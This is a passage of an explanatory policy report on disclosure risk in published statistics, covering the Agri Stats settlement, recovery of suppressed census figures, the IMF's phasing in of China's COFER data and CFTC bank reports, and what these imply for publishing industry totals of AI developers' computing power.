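| At least three processors, none with more than 70 percent of the data | Find a sole rival's exact figure by subtraction |
| At least three plants in each quartile | Read one plant's figure from a quartile average |
| Data at least 45 days old on average, and production decisions at least 90 days old | React to a rival's move straight away |

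The 45-day rule applies to each month's figures as a whole. Agri Stats could not report February's figures until 1 April, when they would be 32 to 59 days old.

The three-processor minimum and the 70 percent limit, which matches the one in USDA's 3/70/20 guideline, apply only if a report covers at least half of US sales in its part of the market. Below that, a report could average the figures of only two processors. The quartile rule counts plants, not companies, so all three plants in a quartile could belong to one firm. Hundepool and colleagues warned statistical agencies about the same mistake. Agri Stats could also tell a processor which quartile it falls in, a coarser ranking.

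Breeder-chick figures would also still help predict supply under the 90-day limit. If chicks placed today lead to more chicken in six months or later, a 90-day-old figure gives about three months' warning. The ban on plant-level rows would prevent a processor from seeing which competitor was expanding, but the processor would still see an industry total.

Other terms would bar Agri Stats employees from helping anyone attribute figures to particular firms, and would allow Agri Stats to forbid customers to do it themselves. A monitor would check compliance for up to seven years. Agri Stats would also have to sell most of its reports to anyone in the United States, so that supermarkets and farmers could see what processors see.

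The court had not approved the settlement when the Federal Register published it in early June 2026, but on 18 May the court had ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime. The public had 60 days to comment, so August was the earliest the court could approve the settlement. The judge must first find that it is in the public interest.

### The safety zone that the US withdrew

For many years US firms had a stricter standard to aim for. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told health care providers that they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five providers, none accounting for more than 25 percent of it. Firms in other industries used this "safety zone" as a guide until the agencies withdrew it in 2023.

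The 25 percent limit strongly protects firms against a rival that subtracts its own figure from the total. If no firm has more than a quarter of the total, the two largest have at most half, and everyone else has at least half. The second-largest firm's estimate of the largest is therefore at least 200 percent too high. A 70 percent limit gives no similar guarantee, as the invented industry with shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent showed under 3/70/20.

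The settlement is stricter about prices than about costs and production. Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep publishing its broader price reports, which anyone can buy. A new price category normally needs requests from three meat buyers and data from at least five processors, none with more than 50 percent of sales. The following table applies the three sets of limits to invented shares of an industry total.

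| Invented shares (percent) | Settlement: 3 firms, none above 70 | New price categories: 5 firms, none above 50 | 1996 zone: 5 firms, none above 25 | Second firm's estimate of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | pass | fail | fail | 65 (44 percent too high) |
| 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | pass | pass | fail | 75 (88 percent too high) |
| 50, 45, 3, 1, 1 | pass | pass | fail | 55 (10 percent too high) |
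| 25, 25, 20, 15, 15 | pass | pass | pass | 75 (200 percent too high) |

The industry with two large firms and three tiny ones passes both of the settlement's tests, even though the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure to within 10 percent. The p-percent rule with $p = 15$ would block that total. The 1996 zone blocks it too, but it also blocks the five-firm industry whose largest firm has a 40 percent share, where the second-largest firm's estimate of the leader's figure is nearly twice the true value.

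In explaining the settlement, the government wrote that even averages can harm competition. It set no new safe level and said authorities should judge case by case how detailed and how old the data are.

### A shared index of three to six AI developers

Suppose AI developers reported their computing power to a third party each quarter and received an industry total in return. With three developers, the total would meet the settlement's count and share limits unless one developer had more than 70 percent of the computing power. It would fail the 1996 test, which requires at least five developers. With five or six, the total could pass that test only if the largest developer had no more than a quarter of the computing power.

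The settlement's rule on quartiles would prevent any breakdown by developer, because it requires at least three in each quartile, or twelve in total, and there are only four developers. The third party could reach twelve by counting data centres instead, but one developer might own every data centre in a quartile. Telling each developer its own quartile would not be safe either, because it would be the same as telling them their rank. A ban on participant lists would achieve as little here as USDA's secrecy about contributors.

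Delaying publication protects some figures better than others. Under the 45-day rule, a total for January to March could appear on 1 May, when the figures would be about 75 days old on average. That may be long enough to stop a developer from responding to a rival's temporary change in usage. It would do much less to hide a data centre, which takes a long time to build and then runs for years. The government similarly noted that meat prices several months old may still be current if buyers renew their contracts only once a year.

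The two harms from such an index, coordination among the developers and exposure to spies, call for different precautions. Coordination becomes easier when rivals receive frequent, reliable figures and can respond to them. They may not need to identify individual firms, as Tyson's use of the national average suggests. AI developers might spend less on computing power if they saw that the industry total had stopped growing, or more if the total showed that they were falling behind. According to the government's explanation, firms may also invest less in new methods if competitors can quickly copy them.

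If developers ever agreed to limit their computing power for safety reasons, they would want figures good enough to reveal cheating. Cartels want such figures too, and the government objected to Agri Stats partly because its audited data made it easier to check on competitors. A rule that delays or blurs the index to prevent coordination would also make the safety agreement harder to verify.

A foreign intelligence service can benefit from a single report, has no need to respond within weeks, and may already hold stolen figures from some of the contributors. Neither a ban on attribution in a customer contract nor a monitor with access to the third party's records would restrain it. A share limit or a ban on rows for single firms would help against both harms, but delay would mainly help against coordination. The European Commission did not object to tractor makers seeing each other's year-old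 sales by name, but a foreign government could still use a list of each AI developer's computing power from last year to decide which developer to target.

The remedies can also conflict. In both competition cases, it was considered a fault that only the sellers saw the data. The Agri Stats settlement is meant to correct this by letting anyone in the United States buy the reports. Wider access would similarly help an AI developer's customers, but it would also make the index easy for an intelligence service to obtain.

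## Recovering withheld figures from US employment statistics

An agency that withholds an unsafe figure also has to stop readers from working it out from the figures it publishes. This is hardest when many of the published figures are totals of others, as in US employment statistics. The government counts workers in about a thousand industries in every county, and the county counts add up to state totals, which add up to national totals. Economists have used these sums to estimate the missing counts they needed for their research.

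### Why one gap is not enough

The figures in this small table are invented.

| Invented workers | Bakeries | Dairies | Mills | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North county | 28 | 30 | 22 | 80 |
| Centre county | 33 | 12 | 25 | 70 |
| South county | 26 | 28 | 46 | 100 |
| All counties | 87 | 70 | 93 | 250 |

Centre has only one dairy, so the agency withholds its employment figure of 12. Any reader can recover it from the rest of the row, since 70 − 33 − 25 = 12. If the agency also withholds Centre's mill figure, a reader can still use the dairy column, where 70 − 30 − 28 = 12. If it then withholds North's dairy figure as well, a reader can work out Centre's mill figure from the mill column, then use Centre's row to find the dairy figure. The agency therefore has to withhold North's mill figure too. Withholding these three safe figures to protect the unsafe one is called complementary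 suppression.

Which cells an agency withholds matters more than how many. In an example from Linehan and Dineen, an agency wants to hide the number of uranium firms in each of two regions. It withholds five of the table's nine cells, but a reader can still recover all five by subtraction because the other four include the national total and the total for one region.

### Finding the narrowest range

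Withholding four cells in the invented table prevents exact recovery, but a reader can still work out limits. Write $a$ and $b$ for North's dairy and mill workers, and $c$ and $d$ for Centre's. The published figures give

$$a+b=52,\quad c+d=37,\quad a+c=42,\quad b+d=47.$$

Therefore $a = 42 - c$, $b = 10 + c$ and $d = 37 - c$. None of the four unknowns can be negative, so $c$ lies between 0 and 37.

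Linear programming can give the range of possible values for each withheld figure in tables too large to solve by hand. It finds the smallest or largest value one quantity can take while all the quantities satisfy a set of sums and limits. Running it twice for each withheld cell, once for the minimum and once for the maximum, produces the tightest range possible from that information.

Extra information can sharply narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the agency publishes a rough range for each withheld figure, giving 0 to 19 for Centre's dairy and 20 to 99 for the other three. Since $b$ must be at least 20, $c$ must be at least 10. Since $d$ must also be at least 20, $c$ can be at most 17. A reader who guesses the midpoint, 13.5, is 12.5 percent too high. That is too close for an agency that wants estimates to be off by at least 15 percent.

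### The gaps in County Business Patterns

The US Census Bureau published ranges of this kind for decades in County Business Patterns, its annual count of workers, payroll and establishments. An establishment is a single business location, and one company may own many. Before 2007, the Bureau used the p-percent rule or a dominance rule to decide which cells to withhold, according to its *County Business Patterns Methodology*. It replaced each withheld employment figure with one of twelve ranges, from 0–19 workers to 100,000 or more.

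Even when the Bureau withheld a cell's total employment, it also published the number of establishments in each size class, such as 5 to 9 or 20 to 49 workers. A hypothetical cell with a range of 20 to 99 workers might have two establishments with 5 to 9 workers and one with 20 to 49. Adding the lower and upper limits of these classes puts total employment between 30 and 67, a range less than half as wide. If a cell has only one establishment, its size class is a range for that establishment's workforce.

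Headwaters Economics, which studies the economies of US counties, describes in its *CBP Documentation* how it estimated withheld employment figures. It assigned a number of workers to each size class, added them up, and moved any total outside the Bureau's range back into it. It tested the method on 2,968,100 records for which the Bureau had published employment, and it considers the accuracy high. But the Bureau thought those records safe to publish, and estimates may be worse for the smaller or more lopsided cells that it withheld.

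Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, set out to estimate every employment figure the Bureau had withheld from the 2002 data. About 1.5 million figures were missing, or two of every three, and the share was even higher in rural areas. Isserman and Westervelt first used the totals for industries and places to find the narrowest possible range for each withheld figure. They then adjusted their estimates repeatedly until these satisfied millions of sums across counties, states and industries. The resulting estimates are consistent with one another and with the published totals, but individual estimates could still be wrong.

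### One estimate for every cell

Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, estimated the withheld figures in every edition from 1975 to 2016. The Bureau had withheld 55 to 70 percent of the most detailed county figures, depending on the year. They used linear programming to choose a single estimate for each cell rather than to find its narrowest range. The program finds the set of estimates closest to the midpoints of the Bureau's ranges, while keeping each estimate within its range and making all the totals add up. Each year has 5 to 7 million cells and takes about 20 minutes to process on Yale's computing cluster.

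Eckert and colleagues did not use the size classes, because the ranges these implied often contradicted the Bureau's own. Isserman and Westervelt had tried to use both. Eckert and colleagues also tried to reproduce that earlier method, but their version did not reach an exact solution in a reasonable time for any year. They found that Isserman and Westervelt's estimates were no longer public, so they could not compare the results directly.

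Eckert and colleagues checked their estimates against the national employment figures, which the Bureau never withheld. The sum of their county figures matched the national total exactly until 1997, fell about 1 percent short from 1998 to 2002, and was less than half a percent short after that. The program also exposed mistakes in the original data. In 14 of the years, no set of numbers could satisfy all the published totals and ranges, so the team widened some ranges, usually by about ten workers.

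They stress that their estimates may not be the true figures, and the invented table shows why. With the same ranges as before, their method would estimate 10 workers for Centre's dairy and 32, 20 and 27 for the other three figures. Every row and column would add up, but all four estimates would be wrong by two workers. For an economist studying a whole industry, errors like these may largely cancel out. A reader who wants one firm's figure needs to know how wide its range is, which a single estimate doesn't show.

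Some withheld figures can be narrowed to a small range. In 2010 the Bureau withheld the number of workers in one branch of farm and forestry services in Autauga County, Alabama, to protect individual companies, and gave only the range 0 to 19. It published 33 workers for the broader sector and 27 for the sector's only other branch in the county, which leaves 6. The Bureau was by then slightly distorting its figures. Allowing for the largest distortion it reported for the two published figures, Eckert and colleagues put the withheld number between 4.7 and 7.3.

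### Using earlier and later quarters

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another count, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, and withholds cells in much the same way. In *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*, Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008) estimated withheld figures from the published totals and from patterns over time. Daniell Toth worked at the Bureau.

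Suppose three industries have 100 workers in total and one of them has 40. If the agency withholds the other two figures, a reader knows only that they add up to 60, so each could be anywhere from 0 to 60. But if one industry had 20 or 21 workers in all the other quarters and the other had 39 or 40, they probably have about 20 and 40 now. So although the withholding is adequate within a single quarter, it gives almost no protection against a reader who also has the figures for the quarters before and after.

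Holan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical model. For industry $j$ in quarter $t$, the number of workers $y_{jt}$ is an underlying level $\theta_{jt}$ plus a random error, and the level drifts a little from one quarter to the next:

$$y_{jt} = \theta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{jt}, \qquad \theta_{jt} = \theta_{j,t-1} + \omega_{jt}.$$

A computer fits the model to each industry, then draws values for the missing quarters that are plausible under the model and agree with every published total. It repeats these two steps many times to produce an estimate of each missing value and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

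Published totals make it harder for an agency to hide individual figures. Three industries over four quarters have twelve separate figures. If the agency also publishes a total for each quarter and an annual total for each industry, the table has 19 figures, all determined by those twelve. The agency has to choose which figures to withhold so that readers can't calculate them from the ones it publishes. Holan and colleagues note that finding the best pattern of gaps is so hard for large tables that agencies rely on shortcuts. They also criticise the practice of choosing the gaps one period at a time, which ignores what readers can learn from other periods.

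They tested the method on 11 real census data sets. In their introduction they report estimates within 1 percent of the true figure "in many instances", but in their abstract they write "several". Eleven sets are too few to show how much of the census is vulnerable. Still, an error of 1 percent is well below the 5 to 15 percent margin that Statistics Netherlands tries to guarantee, and they achieved it without leaked data.

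The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses cell suppression for its quarterly census, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025). The paper explains that business data are difficult to protect because the unusual records are the large companies, whose contributions readers want to study.

### Adding noise, and then banning it

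The Census Bureau made a bigger change to County Business Patterns. Starting with the 2007 figures, it multiplied each establishment's employment and payroll by a random factor before adding them up, a method called noise infusion. Three Census Bureau statisticians had described the method in 1998, so the change was not simply a response to Isserman and Westervelt.

If a dairy has 50 workers and a factor of 1.08, the Bureau counts 54 workers for it in every table. A reader who subtracts one published total from another to isolate the dairy therefore gets 54. In a cell with many establishments, some factors are above 1 and others below, so the errors partly cancel out and large totals stay accurate.

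The Bureau also told readers roughly how much noise each cell contained: less than 2 percent, 2 to 5 percent, or more. These ranges help researchers, but they also let Eckert and colleagues put limits on the Autauga figure. Even after it began adding noise, the Bureau withheld about 12 percent of county figures between 2007 and 2016 to protect individual companies. It also sorted establishments into size classes before adding noise to their employment, so the classes still gave a true range for a lone establishment.

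The Bureau later closed some of these gaps. From 2017 it published a cell only if it had at least three establishments, though one company could own all of them. Eckert and colleagues could no longer apply their method directly, because a missing cell might now mean either that the Bureau had withheld it or that the county had no such business. In 2018 the Bureau replaced the ranges with noisy employment figures.

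The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise infusion in an order that took effect on 4 June 2026. The order makes coarsening (publishing broader categories) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, according to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families objects in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the department invited no public comment and overrode the agencies' technical experts. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), many data experts say the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to publish useful figures for small areas while protecting confidentiality.

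The Census Bureau now warns that its published description of the noise method is out of date and says it is evaluating alternatives. If it goes back to withholding cells, it will have to decide again whether to publish ranges and small establishment counts for those cells. The order does not cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which belongs to a different department.

### Breaking down an AI total

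A regulator that publishes figures on AI computing power would face the same problem with far fewer firms. Suppose again that five developers, A to E, have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units. Their total of 100 comfortably passes the tests. The regulator then adds a breakdown by chip type, and everyone in the industry knows which developers use which chips.

| Invented chip type | Developers using it | Computing power |
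|---|---|---|
| X | A | 40 |
| Y | B, D, E | 40 |
| Z | C | 20 |
| All chips | A to E | 100 |

The regulator withholds the figures for X and Z because each would reveal one developer's computing power. An outsider can subtract Y from the total and learn that A and C have 60 between them, so A could have anywhere from 0 to 60. But C knows its own figure is 20, so it can calculate that A has exactly 40, and A can work out C's figure in the same way. Complementary suppression fails here because the other withheld figure, which should protect A's, covers only a rival.

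Coarsening doesn't solve the problem either. If the regulator merges X and Z, it publishes the 60 that readers could already find by subtraction. If it merges Y with X, readers can subtract the result from the total to find Z, which is C's figure. If it merges Y with Z, they can find A's figure the same way. The regulator can publish the total on its own, but adding any part of the breakdown by chip type exposes a firm's figure.

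The figure for Y also helps D estimate B's units, although three developers contribute to it. From the total alone, D could infer only that B had at most 90 units. The figure for Y lowers that maximum to 30, and B actually has 25. The estimate of 30 is 20 percent too high, so Y passes the p-percent rule at $p = 15$. But B holds 62.5 percent of Y, so Y would fail a 60 percent limit on one firm's share.

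A breakdown by country would often be as risky as one by chip type. If only one developer has a data centre in a country, the figure for that country is the developer's own, and withholding it would require withholding at least one other figure.

Dividing the total by purpose is safer if all the developers both train models and run them for customers. Suppose that, in order from A to E, they use 28, 11, 6, 4 and 1 units for training and 12, 14, 14, 6 and 4 for everything else. Both totals are 50, and both pass. B can estimate A's training at 39 units, which is 39 percent too high. B still learns something, since it could tell from the industry total only that A used no more than 75 units for all purposes. If the regulator then divided training by chip type, the first problem would return.

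The regulator also can't withhold what others publish. If C announced its own 20 units, or a chip maker published how much of type Z it had supplied, any outsider could calculate A's figure from the table even with X and Z withheld. A second regulator could accidentally reveal A's figure by publishing a similar table with different cells withheld. And if the first regulator withheld X only in the quarters when it failed a test, outsiders could estimate A's missing figure closely from the quarters on either side, unless A had just opened or closed a large data centre.

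## Identifying a member when the group changes: China's currency reserves and US bank positions

Readers can also estimate a contributor's figure when it joins or leaves the group by comparing the totals before and after. If a regulator publishes a total for four developers and later a total for five, the difference is the newcomer's figure plus any change in the other four's total. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) have faced this problem with much larger groups. The IMF publishes data on the currencies in which countries hold their reserves, and the CFTC publishes data on banks' positions in futures markets.

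### Subtracting last quarter's total

Write $T_1$ for the total before the newcomer joins, $T_2$ for the total afterwards, $x$ for the newcomer's figure and $\Delta$ for the combined change in everyone else's figures. Then

$$T_2 - T_1 = x + \Delta.$$

In an invented example, developers B to E have 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of computing power, a total of 60. The next quarter, A joins with 40 units and the other four grow by 5 percent to 63, making the new total 103. A reader who assumes the other four did not grow would subtract 60 and estimate A at 43, which is 7.5 percent too high. Assuming 4 percent growth would put the other four at 62.4 and A at 40.6, only 1.5 percent too high. These estimates are possible even though both totals comfortably pass the minimum-count, dominance and p-percent rules.

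A small newcomer is much safer. If E joins the other four, who had 95 units and grow by 5 percent, the total rises by 9.75, nearly double E's 5 units. Even the reader who expects the four to grow by 4 percent estimates E at 5.95 units, 19 percent too high. The same subtraction works when a contributor leaves, or when everyone knows that one has paused.

### How the IMF added China

Central banks hold foreign currencies as insurance against economic shocks. Every quarter the IMF asks them how much they hold in dollars, euros, yen and other currencies, in a survey called Currency Composition of Official Foreign Exchange Reserves (COFER). The survey covers 149 countries and other entities, most of which report voluntarily (Kwende and Nephew 2025, *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF's COFER Data*). Only four IMF staff see individual answers, and the IMF publishes only world totals.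 A country's total reserves are usually public, so the confidential part of its answer is the mix of currencies.

China, the largest holder, began reporting the currency composition of its reserves to the IMF with the figures for the second quarter of 2015, which the IMF published on 30 September that year. Business Standard's *China begins disclosing reserves portfolio to IMF* quotes the IMF saying that China had reported "a representative portfolio on a partial basis" and would reach full coverage in two to three years. The Chinese government told the IMF that the reported part had broadly the same composition as the whole, according to Treasury & Risk's *China Reports FX Reserves to IMF* (2015). China wanted the IMF to recognise the renminbi as a major reserve currency, and President Xi Jinping had just acknowledged the importance of meeting the transparency standards of the other major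 reserve currencies.

Readers knew that China had joined. The analyst Chandler (2015) pointed out that the number of reporters had risen from 145 to 146. The IMF also named reporters for the first time, listing China among the 96 that had agreed to be named.

Kwende and Nephew explain phasing in only in general terms and do not name China. When a country with large or unusual holdings started or stopped reporting, IMF staff smoothed the change to prevent "residual disclosure", in which readers could work out the country's currency mix from the change in the totals. They say staff were still phasing in data from countries with large reserves for this reason before 2018. The dates fit China's timetable, so this is very probably why its figures entered gradually.

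The IMF also stopped publishing separate figures for advanced economies and for emerging and developing economies when it published the list of names. Its *Update on Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2015) explains that this was again to avoid residual disclosure. China would have made up a much larger part of the emerging-economy figures than of the world total. Staff reconsidered the decision in 2025 and kept it, so readers still cannot see how the two groups differ.

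### What analysts could infer about China's dollars

A reader can estimate a newcomer's mix from the change in the published shares. Suppose that the existing reporters hold a share $S_1$ of their reserves in dollars and that the newcomer, with a share $s$, accounts for a fraction $w$ of the new total. If the others' share stays the same, the new published share is $S_2 = (1-w)S_1 + ws$, so

$$s = \frac{S_2 - (1-w)S_1}{w}.$$

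If the others' share does change, the estimate of $s$ is wrong by that change multiplied by $(1-w)/w$. In an invented example, the existing reporters hold 900 units, 60 percent of them in dollars, and a newcomer holds 100 units, 80 percent of them in dollars. The published share rises to 62 percent, and a reader can calculate the newcomer's 80 percent exactly. But if the others' share falls by half a point in the same quarter, the error is 9 times that, or 4.5 points, and the reader's estimate is 75.5 percent.

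Phasing in the newcomer's data makes the multiplier larger at first. If the newcomer initially reports a representative 10 of its 100 units, the multiplier is 90, and the same half-point change produces a 45-point error. Once all 100 units are included, the multiplier is 9 again, but the others have had two or three years to change their mix. If their dollar share has fallen by 2 points, the reader's estimate is 18 points too low.

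The reader also needs to know $w$, and the IMF's figures gave a clue. The IMF listed reserves as "unallocated" when it did not know their currencies. According to IMF (2017), these reserves fell from \$4,104 billion at the end of 2015 to \$2,893 billion a year later. The falls in the first three quarters of 2016 were \$289 billion, \$279 billion and \$278 billion, which are even enough to look scheduled. The IMF did not say how much of the fall came from China, and changes in other countries' reserves and reporting also affected the total.

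Capital Economics' *What do the new COFER data tell us about China's reserves* tentatively concluded that China held a larger share of its reserves than average in US dollars, pounds and Australian dollars, and a smaller share in euros and yen. Any such conclusion depends on how much other countries changed their holdings.

China's foreign exchange regulator later gave a figure that suggests the inference about dollars was wrong. Dollar assets were 58 percent of China's reserves in 2014, down from 79 percent in 1995, according to FX Markets' *China discloses FX portfolio for first time*. The published world share was probably higher than China's in 2014, since it was still 56 percent in mid-2025 after a long decline. The regulator gave no figures for 2015 to 2018, when China may have bought more dollars.

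The IMF's later estimates support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because they cover many countries and depend on the method of estimation. When Kwende and Nephew's colleagues estimated the currencies of all the unallocated reserves back to 2000, the world's dollar share before 2018 was slightly lower than the published one. The missing countries, of which China was the largest until 2015, therefore seemed to hold a smaller share of their reserves in dollars than average.

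### Smoothing exits and filling gaps

The IMF has to hide departures too. Kwende and Nephew describe how staff treat a country that stops reporting:

- For the first four quarters, they apply its last reported currency shares to its reserves.
- After that, if it holds less than 2 percent of the world's reserves (about \$258 billion in mid-2025), they switch to the average shares of countries with a similar mix. The change should be lost among ordinary quarterly movements.
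- If it is larger and has an unusual mix, they move towards that average gradually. Each quarter's shares are 80 percent the previous quarter's and 20 percent the average of similar countries.

Under the third method, the country's last report still has a weight of 51 percent after three quarters of blending and 11 percent after ten, so a reader sees a slow drift instead of a jump.

In December 2025 the IMF also abolished the unallocated category. Staff now estimate the currency shares of every country that does not report, mostly from the averages of similar countries. If such a country later joins, its own figures replace the estimate. In the invented example, if staff had assumed that the newcomer held 75 percent of its reserves in dollars and it then reported its true 80 percent, the published dollar share would rise by only half a point. To work out the 80 percent from that rise, a reader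 would also have to guess the 75 percent that staff had assumed.

These methods have drawbacks for economists who use the data. Kwende and Nephew acknowledge that the earlier smoothing could hide real patterns or suggest trends that did not exist. The new method makes the series more consistent, but IMF staff now estimate part of it. The unallocated share was about 7 percent in mid-2025 and far larger in earlier years. The IMF now publishes the estimated share of reserves.

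### Banks that enter a futures report

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A trader with a long position has agreed to buy, and one with a short position has agreed to sell. Each month the CFTC's Bank Participation Report gives the total long and total short positions of US banks and of non-US banks in each market.

The CFTC's *Explanatory Notes* say that the report covers only markets in which at least five banks hold positions large enough to report. If a market has fewer than four US banks or fewer than four non-US banks, the CFTC gives only the total number of banks, not the number in each group. It still publishes each group's positions, so a figure for US banks may come from just one or two of them. A market with fewer than eight banks cannot have four in each group, so its group counts are always missing. In a market with eight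 or more, missing counts mean that one group has at most three banks.

In August 2008 the short position of US banks in silver futures jumped. According to Sherrod (2010), *Statement of Steve Sherrod, Acting Director of Surveillance, Division of Market Oversight*, many people inferred that one trader had dramatically increased its position. He checked the CFTC's Commitments of Traders report, which sorts all large traders by type, and found no matching change. The total number of open contracts had not changed much either.

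Sherrod offered two possible explanations. A trader with a short position might have changed its classification from non-bank to bank, or a bank might have taken over a non-bank's position through a merger or acquisition. In either case, nobody would have sold any more silver. He did not say whether either had happened, because the law generally bars the CFTC from disclosing any one trader's position.

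Either explanation would make re-identification easier, because the jump would be close to one firm's entire position, differing only by what the other US banks traded that month. Mergers are also usually public, which would help readers identify the firm.

In October 2012 the CFTC itself announced that its report now included the gold and silver positions of one "newly classified non-U.S. bank", which had described itself as a bank on its latest registration form. Anyone could estimate the newcomer's positions by subtracting September's figures for non-US banks from October's, though with an error that depended on the other banks' trading. The notice kept readers from mistaking the change for a surge in trading, but it also revealed that the change came from a single bank.

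Under the 2012 notes to its *Bank Participation Report*, the CFTC classified traders by their own descriptions of their business. The current notes add that CFTC staff must approve the classification and that traders with several lines of business must name the main one. These requirements should make accidental entries less common, though the CFTC does not present them as a confidentiality measure.

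### Adding a fifth AI developer

A regulator could try similar methods when developer A joins the invented group of four. In the table, A has 40 units throughout and the others grow by 5 percent a quarter, but the reader expects them to grow by 4 percent.

| Invented method | Reader's estimate of A | Cost to readers of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Add A at once | 40.6 (1.5 percent too high) | None |
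| Phase A in over four quarters | 42.7 (7 percent too high) | The total is too low for three quarters, and its growth is misleading |
| Merge the developers with other firms that have 940 units | 50 (25 percent too high) | No figure for the developers alone |
| Freeze the group at B to E | None | The total leaves out the largest developer |

Phasing in gives the other four developers' figures more time to change, but the reader's final estimate is still well within 15 percent of the true figure. Phasing in worked better for China because China joined a much larger group and wanted to hide only its mix of currencies. Countries' total reserves were already known, so the IMF could publish the amount it had not yet broken down by currency. If the AI regulator also published A's uncounted units, readers could add them to the published total and estimate A's figure as closely as if A had joined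 all at once.

Merging helps only if the other firms are large and hard to predict. Combining subgroups of the five developers would not hide the jump in their overall total. The regulator could instead wait and add two newcomers at once. The jump would then show only their sum, but each newcomer could subtract its own figure to estimate the other's. The wait might also last years in an industry this small.

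Freezing the group protects A only while no other published figure includes A. If the regulator published the frozen total of 63 beside a full total of 103, anyone could calculate A's 40 units exactly. If the regulator later added A to the group, the jump would appear then.

Freezing the group also causes a problem when a contributor leaves. The IMF can fill such a gap with the average of similar countries, but if the largest of five developers leaves, none of the others resembles it. The regulator could carry forward the missing firm's last figure, but that would soon be out of date in a fast-growing industry. If the regulator also followed the IMF in publishing what share of the total was estimated, a reader could multiply that share by the total to recover the firm's last confidential figure.

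## Industry totals for AI computing power

The worked examples assume that a regulator already has every developer's figure. In the United States, the Commerce Department came closest to collecting such figures in 2024, but it appears never to have finished its rule for doing so. Energy agencies collect related data on the electricity that data centres use, and in late 2026 they were preparing larger surveys. How much a total from any of these collections would reveal about individual firms depends on how well outsiders can already estimate each firm's share.

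### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make AI companies report on their most powerful models and computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, set out how it would do this in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

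- train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic);
- acquire or build a computing cluster whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits a second and could in theory perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second.

A cluster right at the second threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the first threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

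Companies would notify the Bureau every quarter. It would then send them questions about their training plans, their security, who held the finished models and what safety tests had found. They would have 30 days to answer. Biden's order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster. The Bureau could have added those figures to get an industry total.

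The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to be over the thresholds. If only two had reported, any minimum-count rule would have prevented it from publishing a total, while 15 might have been enough for a total and a few breakdowns. The range was wide partly because the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The Bureau relied on outside estimates for that claim, citing a public list of large models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power goes into AI.

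A company that had reported once would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. An agency adding up these reports would need to leave companies with nothing to report out of its count of contributors, because five filers give no more protection than three if two of them report zero.

The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. It relied on the Defense Production Act, and section 705 of that Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The Bureau did not plan to publish an industry total and did not address whether the ban would cover one.

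President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. The Bureau had not yet issued a final rule, and a general freeze on new regulations paused the proposal, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group ARI. The department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the final stage, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows, but no final version appears to have followed.

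### Counting electricity instead

The US Energy Information Administration has tried to measure computing sites before. According to the reporter Laila Kearney, it used emergency powers in 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive.

EIA's second attempt has been slower. In a press release, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, Northern Virginia, and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and asked each to report on at least one data centre. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) said the pilot results would not be official statistics and that it planned a mandatory survey after evaluating them.

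On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a yearly national survey, Form EIA-872, covering every data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the official notice. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law that protects statistical data. It plans to run the survey in 2027 and is taking comments until 26 January. It did not say in the notice whether companies would have to answer.

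A national total with 1,400 contributors would protect individual firms' figures very well. It would also reveal little about AI developers, because it would include banks, cloud companies and firms that rent out server space. EIA would also be collecting data by building, and a building may house several developers' chips, while a developer may use chips in many buildings.

The risk would come from breaking totals down, for example by state. A Harvard-led study of very large data centres found only two in Wyoming. If EIA published their combined electricity use and a different company ran each, either company could subtract its own use to get the other's exactly.

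Congress may soon add a second source. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of electricity suppliers. EIA already publishes Form 861 sales for each supplier, split into groups such as residential and industrial customers. If it published sales to computing sites the same way, the figure for a small supplier with one large data centre would reveal that site's consumption.

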